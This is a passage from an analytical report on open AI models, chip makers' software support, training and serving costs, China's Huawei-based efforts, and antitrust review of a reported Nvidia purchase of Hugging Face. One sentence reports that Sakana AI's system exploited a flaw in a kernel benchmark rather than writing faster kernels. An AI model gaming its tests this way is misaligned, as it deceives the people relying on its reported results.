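Open models change this calculation because everyone can share one port. AMD doesn't need DeepSeek's permission to write kernels for DeepSeek's models, and once AMD has added those kernels to vLLM, even a company that spends $10,000 a year on chips can use them. AMD now often announces support for a major open model on the day of its release. Less famous models aren't supported until someone decides to do the work.

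Measurements on the same model suggest that the remaining penalty is moderate and depends on the task. In AMD's first results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in August 2024, a server with eight MI300X chips ran Meta's Llama 2 70B at within a few percent of the speed of a server with eight Nvidia H100s. The MI300X's theoretical speed for 8-bit arithmetic is about 32% higher, so AMD achieved about 76% as much of its chip's theoretical speed as Nvidia did (1 ÷ 1.32). Software probably accounts for much of the gap, though chips also differ in how close they can come to their theoretical peak.

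Newer comparisons show that AMD's difficulty has shifted to combining optimizations. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, started a public benchmark in October 2025 that reruns open models on Nvidia and AMD chips as their software changes. In February 2026 results, AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision. It fell behind when testers combined 4-bit weights with methods for spreading the model over several servers, even though AMD's software could handle each of these separately. Big inference companies use such combinations to cut costs, but a business that runs a medium-sized model on one server doesn't need them.

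A slower chip can still be better value. If an AMD server runs a model 20% more slowly but costs 30% less to rent, it produces about 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14 times as many tokens per dollar. AMD can therefore attract customers despite weak software, but it has to charge less, which leaves it less money to improve the software.

Developers have had trouble using PyTorch on Google's TPUs because PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, while Google's TPU compiler works best when it has the whole sequence beforehand. For years, developers had to adapt their code or switch to JAX, the framework Google uses itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta on a project called TorchTPU to make PyTorch code run on TPUs with few changes. Google's add-on for vLLM does something similar for people who only want to run a model. Compatibility with PyTorch matters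 more now that Google is supplying TPUs to other companies, whose engineers mostly know PyTorch.

AI may further weaken the tie to CUDA by writing the kernels. This task suits AI because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure its speed. In KernelBench, a Stanford test from February 2025, the best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of problems. Three months later, Google announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving code, had sped up an important kernel for training Gemini on TPUs by 23%. Coding models have improved greatly since then, and porting software to another chip, which once took a team of specialists, may soon take only a few people supervising AI.

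The tests have to be sound, though. In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI withdrew some impressive results because its system had exploited a flaw in the test instead of writing faster kernels. AI also helps Nvidia's engineers as much as AMD's, so Nvidia may stay ahead on the newest techniques. But for a model that is a few months old, AI-written kernels should help AMD more, because it is missing more of them.

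## Who can train and deploy open models under these conditions?

Good software for AMD's or Google's chips helps only people who can get the chips. Training a model from scratch can take a thousand accelerators for two months, while a laptop is enough to run a small one. Chipmakers therefore have much more power over people who train open models from scratch than over people who run small ones.

### What each stage costs

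| Stage | Example | Hardware | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Cost at $6.25 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | $2.75 million | $8.6 million |
| Fine-tuning | SEA-LION v3, 70 billion | 128 H100s and 64 H200s for up to three weeks | $152,000 | $476,000 |
| Serving at scale | Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion | 8 GPUs with 80 GB each | $140,000 a year | $438,000 a year |
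| Running locally | Xing4.0, 29 billion | A computer with about 24 GB of memory | No rent | No rent |

The Olmo figures come from the Allen Institute for AI's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025). SEA-LION is a Singaporean adaptation of Meta's Llama for Southeast Asian languages, and its figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Xing 4 is a family of models from China Telecom, and *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hardware needed to run the largest one.

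Ai2 used the $2 rate in 2025, but some buyers now pay much more. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used Amazon's price of $14.21 an hour for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip with about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. That is about $6.25 for the amount of computing an H100 can do in an hour. Amazon charges this price for short reservations, so a large customer with a long contract would probably pay between $2 and $6.25.

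### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. The final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 project, which also produced a 7-billion-parameter model, used 8.34 million H100-hours. Experiments and failed runs accounted for 82% of those hours. At $2 an hour, the computing comes to about $17 million.

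Switzerland's public AI project had a similar experience. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, of which the logged training runs used about 2 million. Some of the rest went to post-training and testing.

Very small models are much cheaper to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of about 2 billion parameters that a small lab pretrained on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, for less than $5,090. But a model with 16 times as many parameters needs 16 times as much computing for each training token, and usually more tokens too.

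Chipmakers have the most influence at the training stage. A large run needs hundreds or thousands of accelerators in one place with fast links between them, and few companies can supply that. Changing chips halfway would mean rewriting and retesting the training code.

Developers can use AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. In 2024, Ai2 trained two copies of its first OLMo model, one on Nvidia's chips and one on AMD's chips in LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and got nearly identical results. It trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia's H100s, but Morrison and colleagues report that it also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data.

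### Fine-tuning

Someone who starts from an open model avoids most of these costs. Turning the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a model that follows instructions took a final 7,128 H100-hours, or about $14,000 at $2 an hour. Turning it into a reasoning model took 96,561 hours, or about $193,000. (Both figures leave out an earlier training step that the two versions share.)

The reasoning version cost more because it learned by trial and error. It wrote long answers to problems, a program checked them, and the training software adjusted the weights to make correct answers more likely. Writing the answers took 87% of the energy. That step is ordinary inference, so a developer could in principle run it on different chips from the ones that update the weights.

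Experiments also make fine-tuning much more expensive. Ai2 spent more than 91% of its computing at each post-training stage on development. A company that experimented as much would spend about $160,000 in total, including the $14,000 run. Many fine-tuners follow a published recipe instead. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, which can be done on a single graphics card if the model is small.

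Chipmakers have less influence over fine-tuners, who can rent eight GPUs for a week from dozens of companies. Fine-tuners depend more on the developer of the original model, which may not release its next one.

### Serving at scale

The 285-billion-parameter Xing model needs eight large GPUs to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the company presented as an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Stored at 4 bits each, those parameters take up 1,400 GB. That exceeds the combined memory of 17 H100s, so in practice a host would need three eight-GPU servers.

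The owner of a server pays for it whether or not anyone is using it. Eight H100s at $2 an hour cost $16 an hour. Open models sold for an average of $0.23 per million tokens in the summer of 2025, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. At that price, $16 buys

$16 ÷ $0.23 ≈ 70 million tokens.

A company that needs fewer than 70 million tokens an hour would do better to buy them from a host that shares its servers among many customers. The host chooses the chips, and it has strong reasons to pick the ones that generate tokens at the lowest cost.

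### Running locally

Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. They conclude that a few power users have moved to very large models while typical developers remain limited by their hardware.

A small share of downloads can produce a mean like that. If 3% of downloads are of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, those downloads alone add about 20 billion to the mean. A 20-billion-parameter model would fit on many good laptops at 4 bits per weight, but most people who want to run their own model cannot run the huge ones that raise the mean.

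The median is weaker evidence that people lack computing power. A 406-million-parameter model takes up less than 1 GB and runs on a phone. Many models of that size are used to search or sort text, which doesn't require a chatbot a thousand times larger. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises researchers to start with small open models even when they could use bigger ones, partly because small open models let them rerun the same analysis later.

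Newer designs also run faster on a laptop. The 29-billion-parameter Xing model is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only 4 billion parameters are active at a time. At 4.5 bits per weight, the whole model takes up about 16 GB, but the processor reads only about 2.25 GB per token. With memory that delivers 100 GB a second, a laptop could generate at most about 44 tokens a second, compared with 6 if it had to read the whole model each time.

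Most people who run models locally already own their chips, so no chipmaker can take away their access to them, but they depend on someone to keep writing fast code for those chips.

### Do open models weaken the owners of computing power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not change who holds power in AI, and that large companies use talk of openness to win favorable policy. Open models let people inspect, reuse and adapt what a company has made. But AI also requires data, labor, development software and computing power, and publishing a model provides none of these. The same few companies can still afford to make the next model, and they rent out the machines that run the current one.

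Lee and colleagues extend the argument to personal computers, where users don't have to rent a machine but chipmakers and Hugging Face still shape the software. Widder co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

Nagle and Yue's evidence suggests the opposite. They studied prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models cost an average of 87% less per token than closed ones and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

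Lower quality alone does not seem to explain the low prices of open models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found them 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

The evidence that competition causes the low prices is weaker. Open models with more hosts were cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. Small models are priced lower and are easier to host, which may explain some of that correlation. OpenRouter also handled less than 1% of the market, and its customers like to shop around.

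Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. OpenAI charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6-sol, a closed model, in October 2026. Other hosts can undercut Moonshot only if they have the weights and enough hardware to run them.

The two papers conflict over whether openness can create real competition. It can do so in serving, because a customer who dislikes one host of DeepSeek-V3 can move to fifteen others, an option that GPT-5 customers who dislike OpenAI's terms don't have. This is hard to reconcile with reading Widder and colleagues as saying that openness changes nothing.

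Competition between companies that host open models would hurt Nvidia only if the hosts could easily switch to other chips. Suppose a host charges $1.00 for a batch of tokens, of which $0.60 pays for Nvidia's chips, $0.20 pays for everything else and $0.20 is profit. If rivals compete away the profit, customers pay $0.80, but Nvidia still collects its $0.60. At a 75% gross margin, $0.45 of that is gross profit. If the lower price attracts more customers, Nvidia sells more chips.

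A few hosts, such as Cerebras, use chips not made by Nvidia. Groq also designs its own, but Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025.

### Who gets scarce chips

When demand for chips exceeds supply, developers can't always get them, even if they have the money. Nvidia decides which orders to fill first and doesn't publish how it decides. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to "allocate fairly" and avoided sending chips to data centers that weren't ready for them. Outsiders can't check this because delivery dates are private. Even a first-come, first-served rule would favor companies that can order years ahead, which few developers of open models can do.

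Nvidia also affects who can rent chips by helping cloud companies finance them. In September 2025, it agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032. A guarantee like this makes it easier to borrow money for a data center. Small developers benefit if more chips come up for rent, but CoreWeave's chips come from Nvidia.

Academic grants come with similar conditions, though most are unwritten. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free time on TPUs and expects them to share their results. In 2024, Amazon announced a $110 million program for university research on Trainium, its AI chip. Nvidia gives researchers free graphics cards and cloud time. These grants help researchers, and the chipmakers gain people who write public code for their chips.

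Public computing programs come closest to an independent supply of computing power. The computing time Switzerland allocated to Apertus would have cost $18 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and the team didn't have to promise anyone a return. But the supercomputer, Alps, uses Nvidia's GH200 chips. When a government buys a supercomputer, its researchers no longer need the cloud companies, but they depend on one chipmaker for several years. Public buyers can choose a chipmaker other than Nvidia, as they did for Frontier and LUMI, which use AMD chips.

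### China as a test of independence

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have had to look for alternatives. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market until the rules tightened.

Huawei offers the most complete replacement. It provides Ascend chips, CANN, and MindSpore, its counterpart to PyTorch. In September 2026, its Ascend team also released the pretraining and post-training code for its openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). With ModelScope as a hub, Chinese developers now have a domestic option at every layer.

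Many claims about "Chinese-trained" models are vague about which stage they mean. These cases have better documentation:

| Model | Work done on Ascend | Scale | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend 910C cards | China Telecom, the developer |
| Xing4.0, 29 billion | All training | Not stated | China Telecom |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | Post-training by an outside team | About 1,000 chips | The team and the Shenzhen government |
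| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Serving | Not stated | DeepSeek |

Xing 4 is the strongest evidence that China can pretrain a large model without Nvidia. An Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so 8,192 of them have the combined peak speed of about 6,500 H100s, six times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. It isn't yet clear how good the model is. China Telecom has released the weights of a preview version but no test scores, according to Faisal.

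The chip also influenced the model's design. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), China Telecom's technical report, explains that the 910C is good at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data. The developers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrow ones, which gives the chip bigger multiplications and fewer steps in between. Training ran about 10% faster. Choices like this could gradually make models suit Huawei's hardware better than Nvidia's, although the developers didn't test the two designs on Nvidia's chips, where wide layers might help too.

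The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much effort it takes to train a model whose design doesn't suit the chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a research institute in Shenzhen, describes post-training the full model on a cluster of Ascend chips, whose size is given in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). With the published training recipe, the chips reached only 11.67% of their theoretical speed. DeepSeek's method for choosing which earlier tokens to use was a large part of the problem. It left the arithmetic circuits mostly idle while the chips fetched scattered data.

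The team changed how the chips shared the work and used an AI agent to help rewrite the slowest kernels, which raised the figure to 34.22%. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, although that model has a simpler design. So Huawei's chips can come fairly close to Nvidia's efficiency, but reaching that efficiency took a specialist team. The project doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain the model.

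*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips have had more success in serving models than in training them. DeepSeek has since made serving easier for others. On December 1, it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for its own customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). This gave Huawei's customers the developer's own code, whereas the kernels DeepSeek published in 2025 were for Nvidia's chips.

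China still doesn't have enough chips. In late 2025, Huawei was shipping less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia. In December, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, in the state-run Global Times).

Huawei's supply is not fully Chinese either. In 2025, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found components from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the 910C. Users abroad can get Xing 4 through Hugging Face. A developer that wants foreign users has to support the chips those users own, and China Telecom provides a version of the model in Nvidia's NVFP4 format.

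### Who gains and who stays dependent

Businesses that buy tokens gain the most from open models. They pay less and can change hosts in an afternoon, so they have little reason to care who made the chips. Hosts get models they didn't pay to train, but they compete on price and mostly buy their chips from Nvidia. They are more exposed to a chip shortage than their customers.

Fine-tuners and local users can keep a model forever once they have downloaded it, but it slowly becomes outdated, and few of them could train a replacement. Nonprofits such as Ai2 can train new models as long as governments and chipmakers keep funding them. If Nvidia withdrew its support, Ai2 would have to find another donor that could provide a thousand chips.

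Chinese developers have shown that a country can reduce its dependence on Nvidia, at considerable expense and with government support. But most of them have moved toward a single domestic supplier, Huawei, which also develops models that compete with theirs. If Huawei gave a lab low priority for chips, the lab could turn to smaller Chinese chipmakers, though it would have to port its software again.

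## Can competition law stop a chipmaker from favoring its own hardware?

If Nvidia broke its promises about Hugging Face, AMD would have no contract to sue over. But governments can use competition law to protect rivals, either by blocking a merger or attaching conditions to it, or by acting later against a dominant company that abuses its position.

Stopping favoritism after it begins takes a long time. The European Commission began investigating Google in 2010 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024. American courts rarely require even a monopolist to help its rivals. The merger review is therefore probably the best chance to prevent bias on Hugging Face, although officials have to predict what Nvidia would do.

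### How authorities judge a merger between layers

Most mergers that governments block are between direct competitors. Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly work at different layers, so the deal would not reduce the number of chip designers. In such cases, officials worry about foreclosure. Under its 2008 guidelines, the European Commission examines whether the merged company could put rivals at a disadvantage, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer as a result. If the answer to any of these questions is clearly no, the foreclosure case fails. The 2023 US guidelines address similar issues.

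If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could favor its own hardware, since a hub's owner sets the rankings, the default code and the order in which engineers write kernels. Whether this could hurt AMD depends on how much AMD needs Hugging Face. If developers could easily move to another hub, worse treatment on Hugging Face would do AMD little harm. But even Nvidia and Alibaba, which have their own hubs, publish their models on Hugging Face.

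The merged company could also use its chips to protect the hub from rivals. For example, Nvidia could give Hugging Face's engineers new hardware months before ModelScope or Ollama got it.

The Justice Department would have to show that the deal was likely to leave chip buyers with higher prices, worse products or less choice, not just that it harmed AMD. Buyers could be harmed gradually if weaker support for AMD's chips on the hub led fewer people to buy them and fewer engineers then wrote software for them. Officials would have to weigh that harm against the deal's benefits, such as more free storage for developers.

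### Would favoring Nvidia's chips pay?

The profit test compares what Nvidia would gain in chip sales with what it would lose on the hub. Suppose, purely for illustration, that biased defaults moved $1 billion of chip sales a year from AMD to Nvidia. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would gain

$1 billion × 0.75 = $750 million

a year, against Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million. If every paying customer left in protest, Nvidia would still be at least $600 million ahead. It would break even by moving only

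$150 million ÷ 0.75 = $200 million

of chip sales, which is about four hours' worth. Even this overstates the loss, because Nvidia would save the cost of serving the customers who left. Hugging Face was only nearing profitability in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*.

This sum does not include most of what Nvidia is paying for. If developers left permanently, Nvidia would lose the hub's entire value as well as a year's revenue.

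Suppose the hub is worth $12 billion to Nvidia, roughly what Hugging Face's stockholders will receive. The bias then pays only if the chance of losing the hub is low enough:

| How long the bias lasts | Gross profit gained | Highest chance of losing the hub at which the bias still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.75 billion | 6% |
| 3 years | $2.25 billion | 19% |
| 5 years | $3.75 billion | 31% |

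Bias is more attractive if the hub is worth less. Nolan reports that Nvidia's earlier offer of $500 million valued Hugging Face at $7 billion. At that value, the one-year figure rises from 6% to 11%.

On these numbers, Nvidia would be foolish to favor its own hardware in a way that developers noticed at once, but a small bias that lasted for years could be very profitable. Rules that make bias easier to detect would change Nvidia's incentives even if no one had to enforce them.

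The $1 billion figure has the weakest support, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many chip purchases depend on a hub's defaults. The true figure is probably close to zero during the chip shortage. The Justice Department could get better evidence by asking mid-sized companies how they chose their chips.

### What the authorities are looking into

According to Stan, Reuters reported on October 28, 2026 that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI." Officials also wanted to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, and what would happen to Hugging Face's competitors. The account comes from two unnamed people. EconoTimes notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

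An inquiry is not a finding. Companies have to notify the government of any US merger this large, so some questions are routine.

The next step in a serious review would be a second request, which demands documents and bars the companies from closing the deal until they have complied and waited again, usually for 30 days. As of October 29, the department had not publicly made a second request or moved to block the deal, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The department doesn't normally announce second requests, so it could have made one privately. There was no public sign of a challenge by early December.

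The questions about Hugging Face are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Early on, investigators were looking at whether Nvidia pressed cloud companies to buy several of its products together, and whether it charged more for networking equipment if a customer also wanted AMD's or Intel's chips, according to The Irish Times' *US launches Nvidia antitrust probe after rivals’ complaints* (2024). New Straits Times (2024) reported that officials were also examining the purchase of Run:ai, which makes job-scheduling software. At the time, Nvidia denied reports that it had received a subpoena.

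The department has since looked at Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, which maintains the Slurm scheduler. It is also asking whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In a shortage, a cloud company that urgently needs 10,000 GPUs might accept networking equipment it doesn't want to get them, and a rival with better equipment would lose the sale.

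Nvidia's financing arrangements to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips could also expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

### The Groq deal

Nvidia has a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior executives moved to Nvidia, but Groq remained a separate company. Most reports value the deal at $20 billion, while PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia’s $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026) gives $17 billion.

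Nvidia and Groq did not file their deal for a competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. The Justice Department is investigating whether they structured it to avoid one and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defends the deal by saying it shows how the American system rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

PYMNTS reports that the department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. A fine might not deter anyone, because the maximum US penalty for failing to notify a merger was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A full year would cost around $19 million, or about 0.1% of the deal's price. If that is all Nvidia risks, a company that fears a merger review has good reason to license another company's technology and hire its staff instead of buying it.

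Groq's later history makes the case less clear-cut. It has kept operating and announced a $350 million funding round in August 2026. But Nvidia planned to invest in the round, which would tie the two companies more closely.

### Reviews outside the United States

France has the most advanced case against Nvidia, but it concerns the company's conduct in the chip market, not Hugging Face. French investigators raided Nvidia in September 2023, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. In a 2024 report on AI, the French authority listed possible abuse by chip suppliers as a risk and mentioned CUDA, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*.

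France's competition authority said on July 9, 2026 that its Nvidia investigation was nearly over. Its staff must now decide whether to issue formal objections or close the case, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. Nvidia could respond to any objections before the authority's board ruled. French law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide sales, or tens of billions of dollars for Nvidia.

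Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have announced a review of the Hugging Face deal. Hugging Face is probably too small for an automatic EU review, because even the lower of the EU's two thresholds requires at least two of the merging companies to each have more than €100 million in EU sales. To meet that requirement, Hugging Face would have to earn most of its worldwide revenue in the EU. But the Commission can review a deal that a member state refers to it, and Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million if the company being bought does substantial business in Germany.

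The UK probably has the power to act. Since 2025, its competition authority has been able to review a deal when one company has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British sales, provided that the other company has a link to the UK. Nvidia probably meets both the market share and sales conditions.

China can also call in deals below its usual thresholds for review. But it would have less influence over Nvidia than it once had, now that Nvidia isn't counting on data-center chip sales there.

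### How earlier deals came out

| Deal | Outcome | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub, $7.5 billion, 2018 | EU approved it without conditions | Developers could leave if Microsoft made GitHub less open |
| Nvidia and Mellanox, $6.9 billion, 2019–2020 | EU approved it without conditions; China imposed several | China feared bundling and poor compatibility with rivals' products |
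| Nvidia and Arm, $40 billion, 2020–2022 | Nvidia gave up after the US sued | Rivals depended on Arm and shared secrets with it |
| Nvidia and Run:ai, about $700 million, 2024 | EU approved it without conditions | Customers had other software that worked with Nvidia's chips |

The European Commission's review of Microsoft's purchase of GitHub is probably the most favorable precedent for Nvidia. GitHub was the main site for sharing code, and Microsoft sold cloud services and programming tools that competed with other companies' products on the site. The Commission considered whether Microsoft would favor its own products and concluded that developers would switch to another site if it did.

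GitHub has continued to work with rival clouds, which suggests the Commission was broadly right. But GitHub gradually lost its independence. When its chief executive announced his departure in August 2025, Microsoft moved GitHub into its AI division and didn't name a successor. Microsoft's biggest gain from the purchase may have been GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant released three years after the review.

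The comparison also fails because Nvidia has more market power in chips than Microsoft had in cloud services. Microsoft was well behind Amazon in 2018, so even if it had biased GitHub toward its own cloud, it could not easily have gained control of the cloud market. Nvidia already leads in chips, and the Commission concluded in the Run:ai case that it was probably dominant in data-center GPUs.

Critics of the deal will probably prefer the Arm case. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to much of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia from buying Arm. It argued that Nvidia could use Arm to undermine those competitors and would see the confidential plans they shared with Arm. Nvidia had promised to keep licensing the designs openly. It also offered conditions to the UK competition authority,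 which found early in its review that they would not solve the problem. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022.

Rival chipmakers give Hugging Face's engineers information about unreleased products, as they do Arm's. But AMD could copy Hugging Face's transformers library at any time, while a chipmaker would need a license to copy Arm's proprietary designs, which years of software depend on. Hugging Face therefore falls somewhere between GitHub and Arm, and how officials treat it will depend largely on how hard they think it would be for developers to leave.

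The Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai partly because Run:ai had a small share of its market and customers had credible alternatives. That reasoning is less helpful to Nvidia in the case of Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is the largest hub outside China and most alternatives to it are poor.

China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of high-speed networking equipment, on several conditions. Nvidia had to sell GPUs and networking equipment separately, keep each compatible with rivals' products, protect rivals' confidential information and keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. It could ask the regulator to lift these conditions after six years. The EU approved the deal without conditions, and US officials are now asking whether Nvidia ties its chips to the same kind of equipment. The EU may have been right about the market in 2019, but Nvidia's position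 in AI chips has grown much stronger since then.

China's conditions have also become part of its trade dispute with the United States. American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling some products that China expected it to supply. China opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and in September 2025 announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken competition law. *Nvidia a promis à la Chine de garder une technologie clé* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that Nvidia apparently also agreed to keep a strategic technology out of the United States to win China's approval.

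### Which remedies would work?

The simplest condition would be a duty to keep Hugging Face's software working with other companies' chips. Nvidia has already promised this in general terms, so a regulator would need to add a measurable requirement, such as having Hugging Face's engineers review code from AMD and Intel as quickly, on average, as code from Nvidia. This would prevent deliberate delay but could not make AMD's kernels fast, since Nvidia has no obligation to write them. Rivals could also complain about delays caused by their own bad code.

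A duty to rank products equally is harder to define. If most visitors own Nvidia cards, a rule that shows the most popular option first will put Nvidia at the top without bias. Hugging Face could instead choose the default according to each visitor's hardware, and publish its ranking formula so that outsiders could check the results. Publishing the formula would help model developers manipulate their position, but a trusted auditor could examine it privately instead.

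The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products in rankings. But it normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is more than Hugging Face has worldwide.

Protecting usage data requires a firewall, meaning a rule that keeps certain information away from certain employees. When Broadcom bought the networking company Brocade in 2017, the FTC made it keep confidential information from Cisco, Broadcom's customer and Brocade's main rival, away from staff who could use it to compete with Cisco. A similar rule could keep Hugging Face's download logs and AMD's product plans away from Nvidia's sales teams and chip designers. Such rules can fail because people change jobs and talk to one another, and an executive in charge of both businesses can't ignore what they know from one when making decisions for the other.

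Publishing some of the data would partly avoid this problem. If Hugging Face released weekly totals by model, country and type of chip, AMD could study demand too. Hugging Face would have to leave out totals for small groups to protect users' privacy, and the detailed logs would still need a firewall.

Checking compliance is the job of a monitoring trustee, an independent expert whom the company pays but who reports to the regulator. A trustee could inspect the ranking code, compare review times and see who had opened the download logs. Outsiders have the most trouble checking these things, so a trustee would raise the chance of detecting bias, which largely determines whether bias is profitable. The trustee would have to serve until after the chip shortage ends, so a five-year appointment might be too short.

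Ownership by a foundation would go further. Meta transferred PyTorch to a foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation in 2022, and Nvidia could do the same with transformers and llama.cpp. This would protect each project's name and rules. But if nearly all the people who review the code still worked for Nvidia, the company would keep much of its practical influence.

A foundation could also own the hub itself, but then Nvidia would get little for its $12.93 billion and would presumably withdraw, leaving others to cover the costs. If those are a little over $150 million a year, as the company's being close to breaking even suggests, ten members could cover them with about $15 million each a year, even if customers stopped paying altogether. Large chipmakers could afford that, but they would have to agree on how to run the hub.

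The last option is to block the deal. This would remove the conflict of interest without years of supervision, which is why American officials have traditionally preferred it to conditions on conduct. If Nvidia contested the decision, the Justice Department would have to win in court. It lost a similar case in 2018, when it tried to stop the telecom company AT&T from buying Time Warner, whose television channels AT&T's rivals also carried. Time Warner's Turner division had offered those rivals arbitration over prices, which weakened the government's argument that AT&T would use the channels against them.

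Nvidia could copy that tactic by offering AMD and others contracts that guarantee equal treatment. Rivals could then enforce those contracts even if the government lost its case or never sued.

Blocking the deal would also leave Hugging Face looking for money. It might find another buyer, such as Salesforce. Nvidia could still hire Hugging Face's best engineers and license its technology, as it did with Groq. A ban on the purchase would achieve less than it seems to if officials can't address that kind of arrangement.

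If the deal goes ahead, a firewall, a published or audited ranking formula and a long-serving trustee seem like the most useful combination. They target the biases that developers would be least likely to notice, and they would burden Nvidia very little if it intends to keep its word.

### Proposals that don't depend on the merger

Lee and colleagues suggest three policies based on their study of llama.cpp. All three could apply whoever owns Hugging Face.

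The first step would be an FTC study. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and it published a report a year later. A new study would examine which file formats people use, how runtimes came to download from Hugging Face by default, and which backends contain one chipmaker's extensions.

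Much of this is already visible in public code, so the FTC would add most by obtaining private records such as download logs and agreements between companies. But a study can't change anyone's behavior by itself, and if this one also took a year, it would end after the date Nvidia expects to close the deal.

The second proposal would require developers who release models above a certain size to supply a tested way to run each model on at least one backend other than CUDA, along with scripts to convert it into standard formats. Lee and colleagues argue that this would shift work from volunteers to the companies that release the models.

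Developers could easily satisfy the rule without helping AMD. A version for ordinary processors doesn't use CUDA, so a huge model that runs very slowly on a CPU would comply. A stricter rule could require a minimum speed on a rival's accelerator, but nonprofits might then have to rent hardware they don't otherwise use. DeepSeek and other foreign developers could ignore the rule, and some American developers might stop publishing their weights. The rule would also make model developers pay for software that mainly helps chipmakers sell chips.

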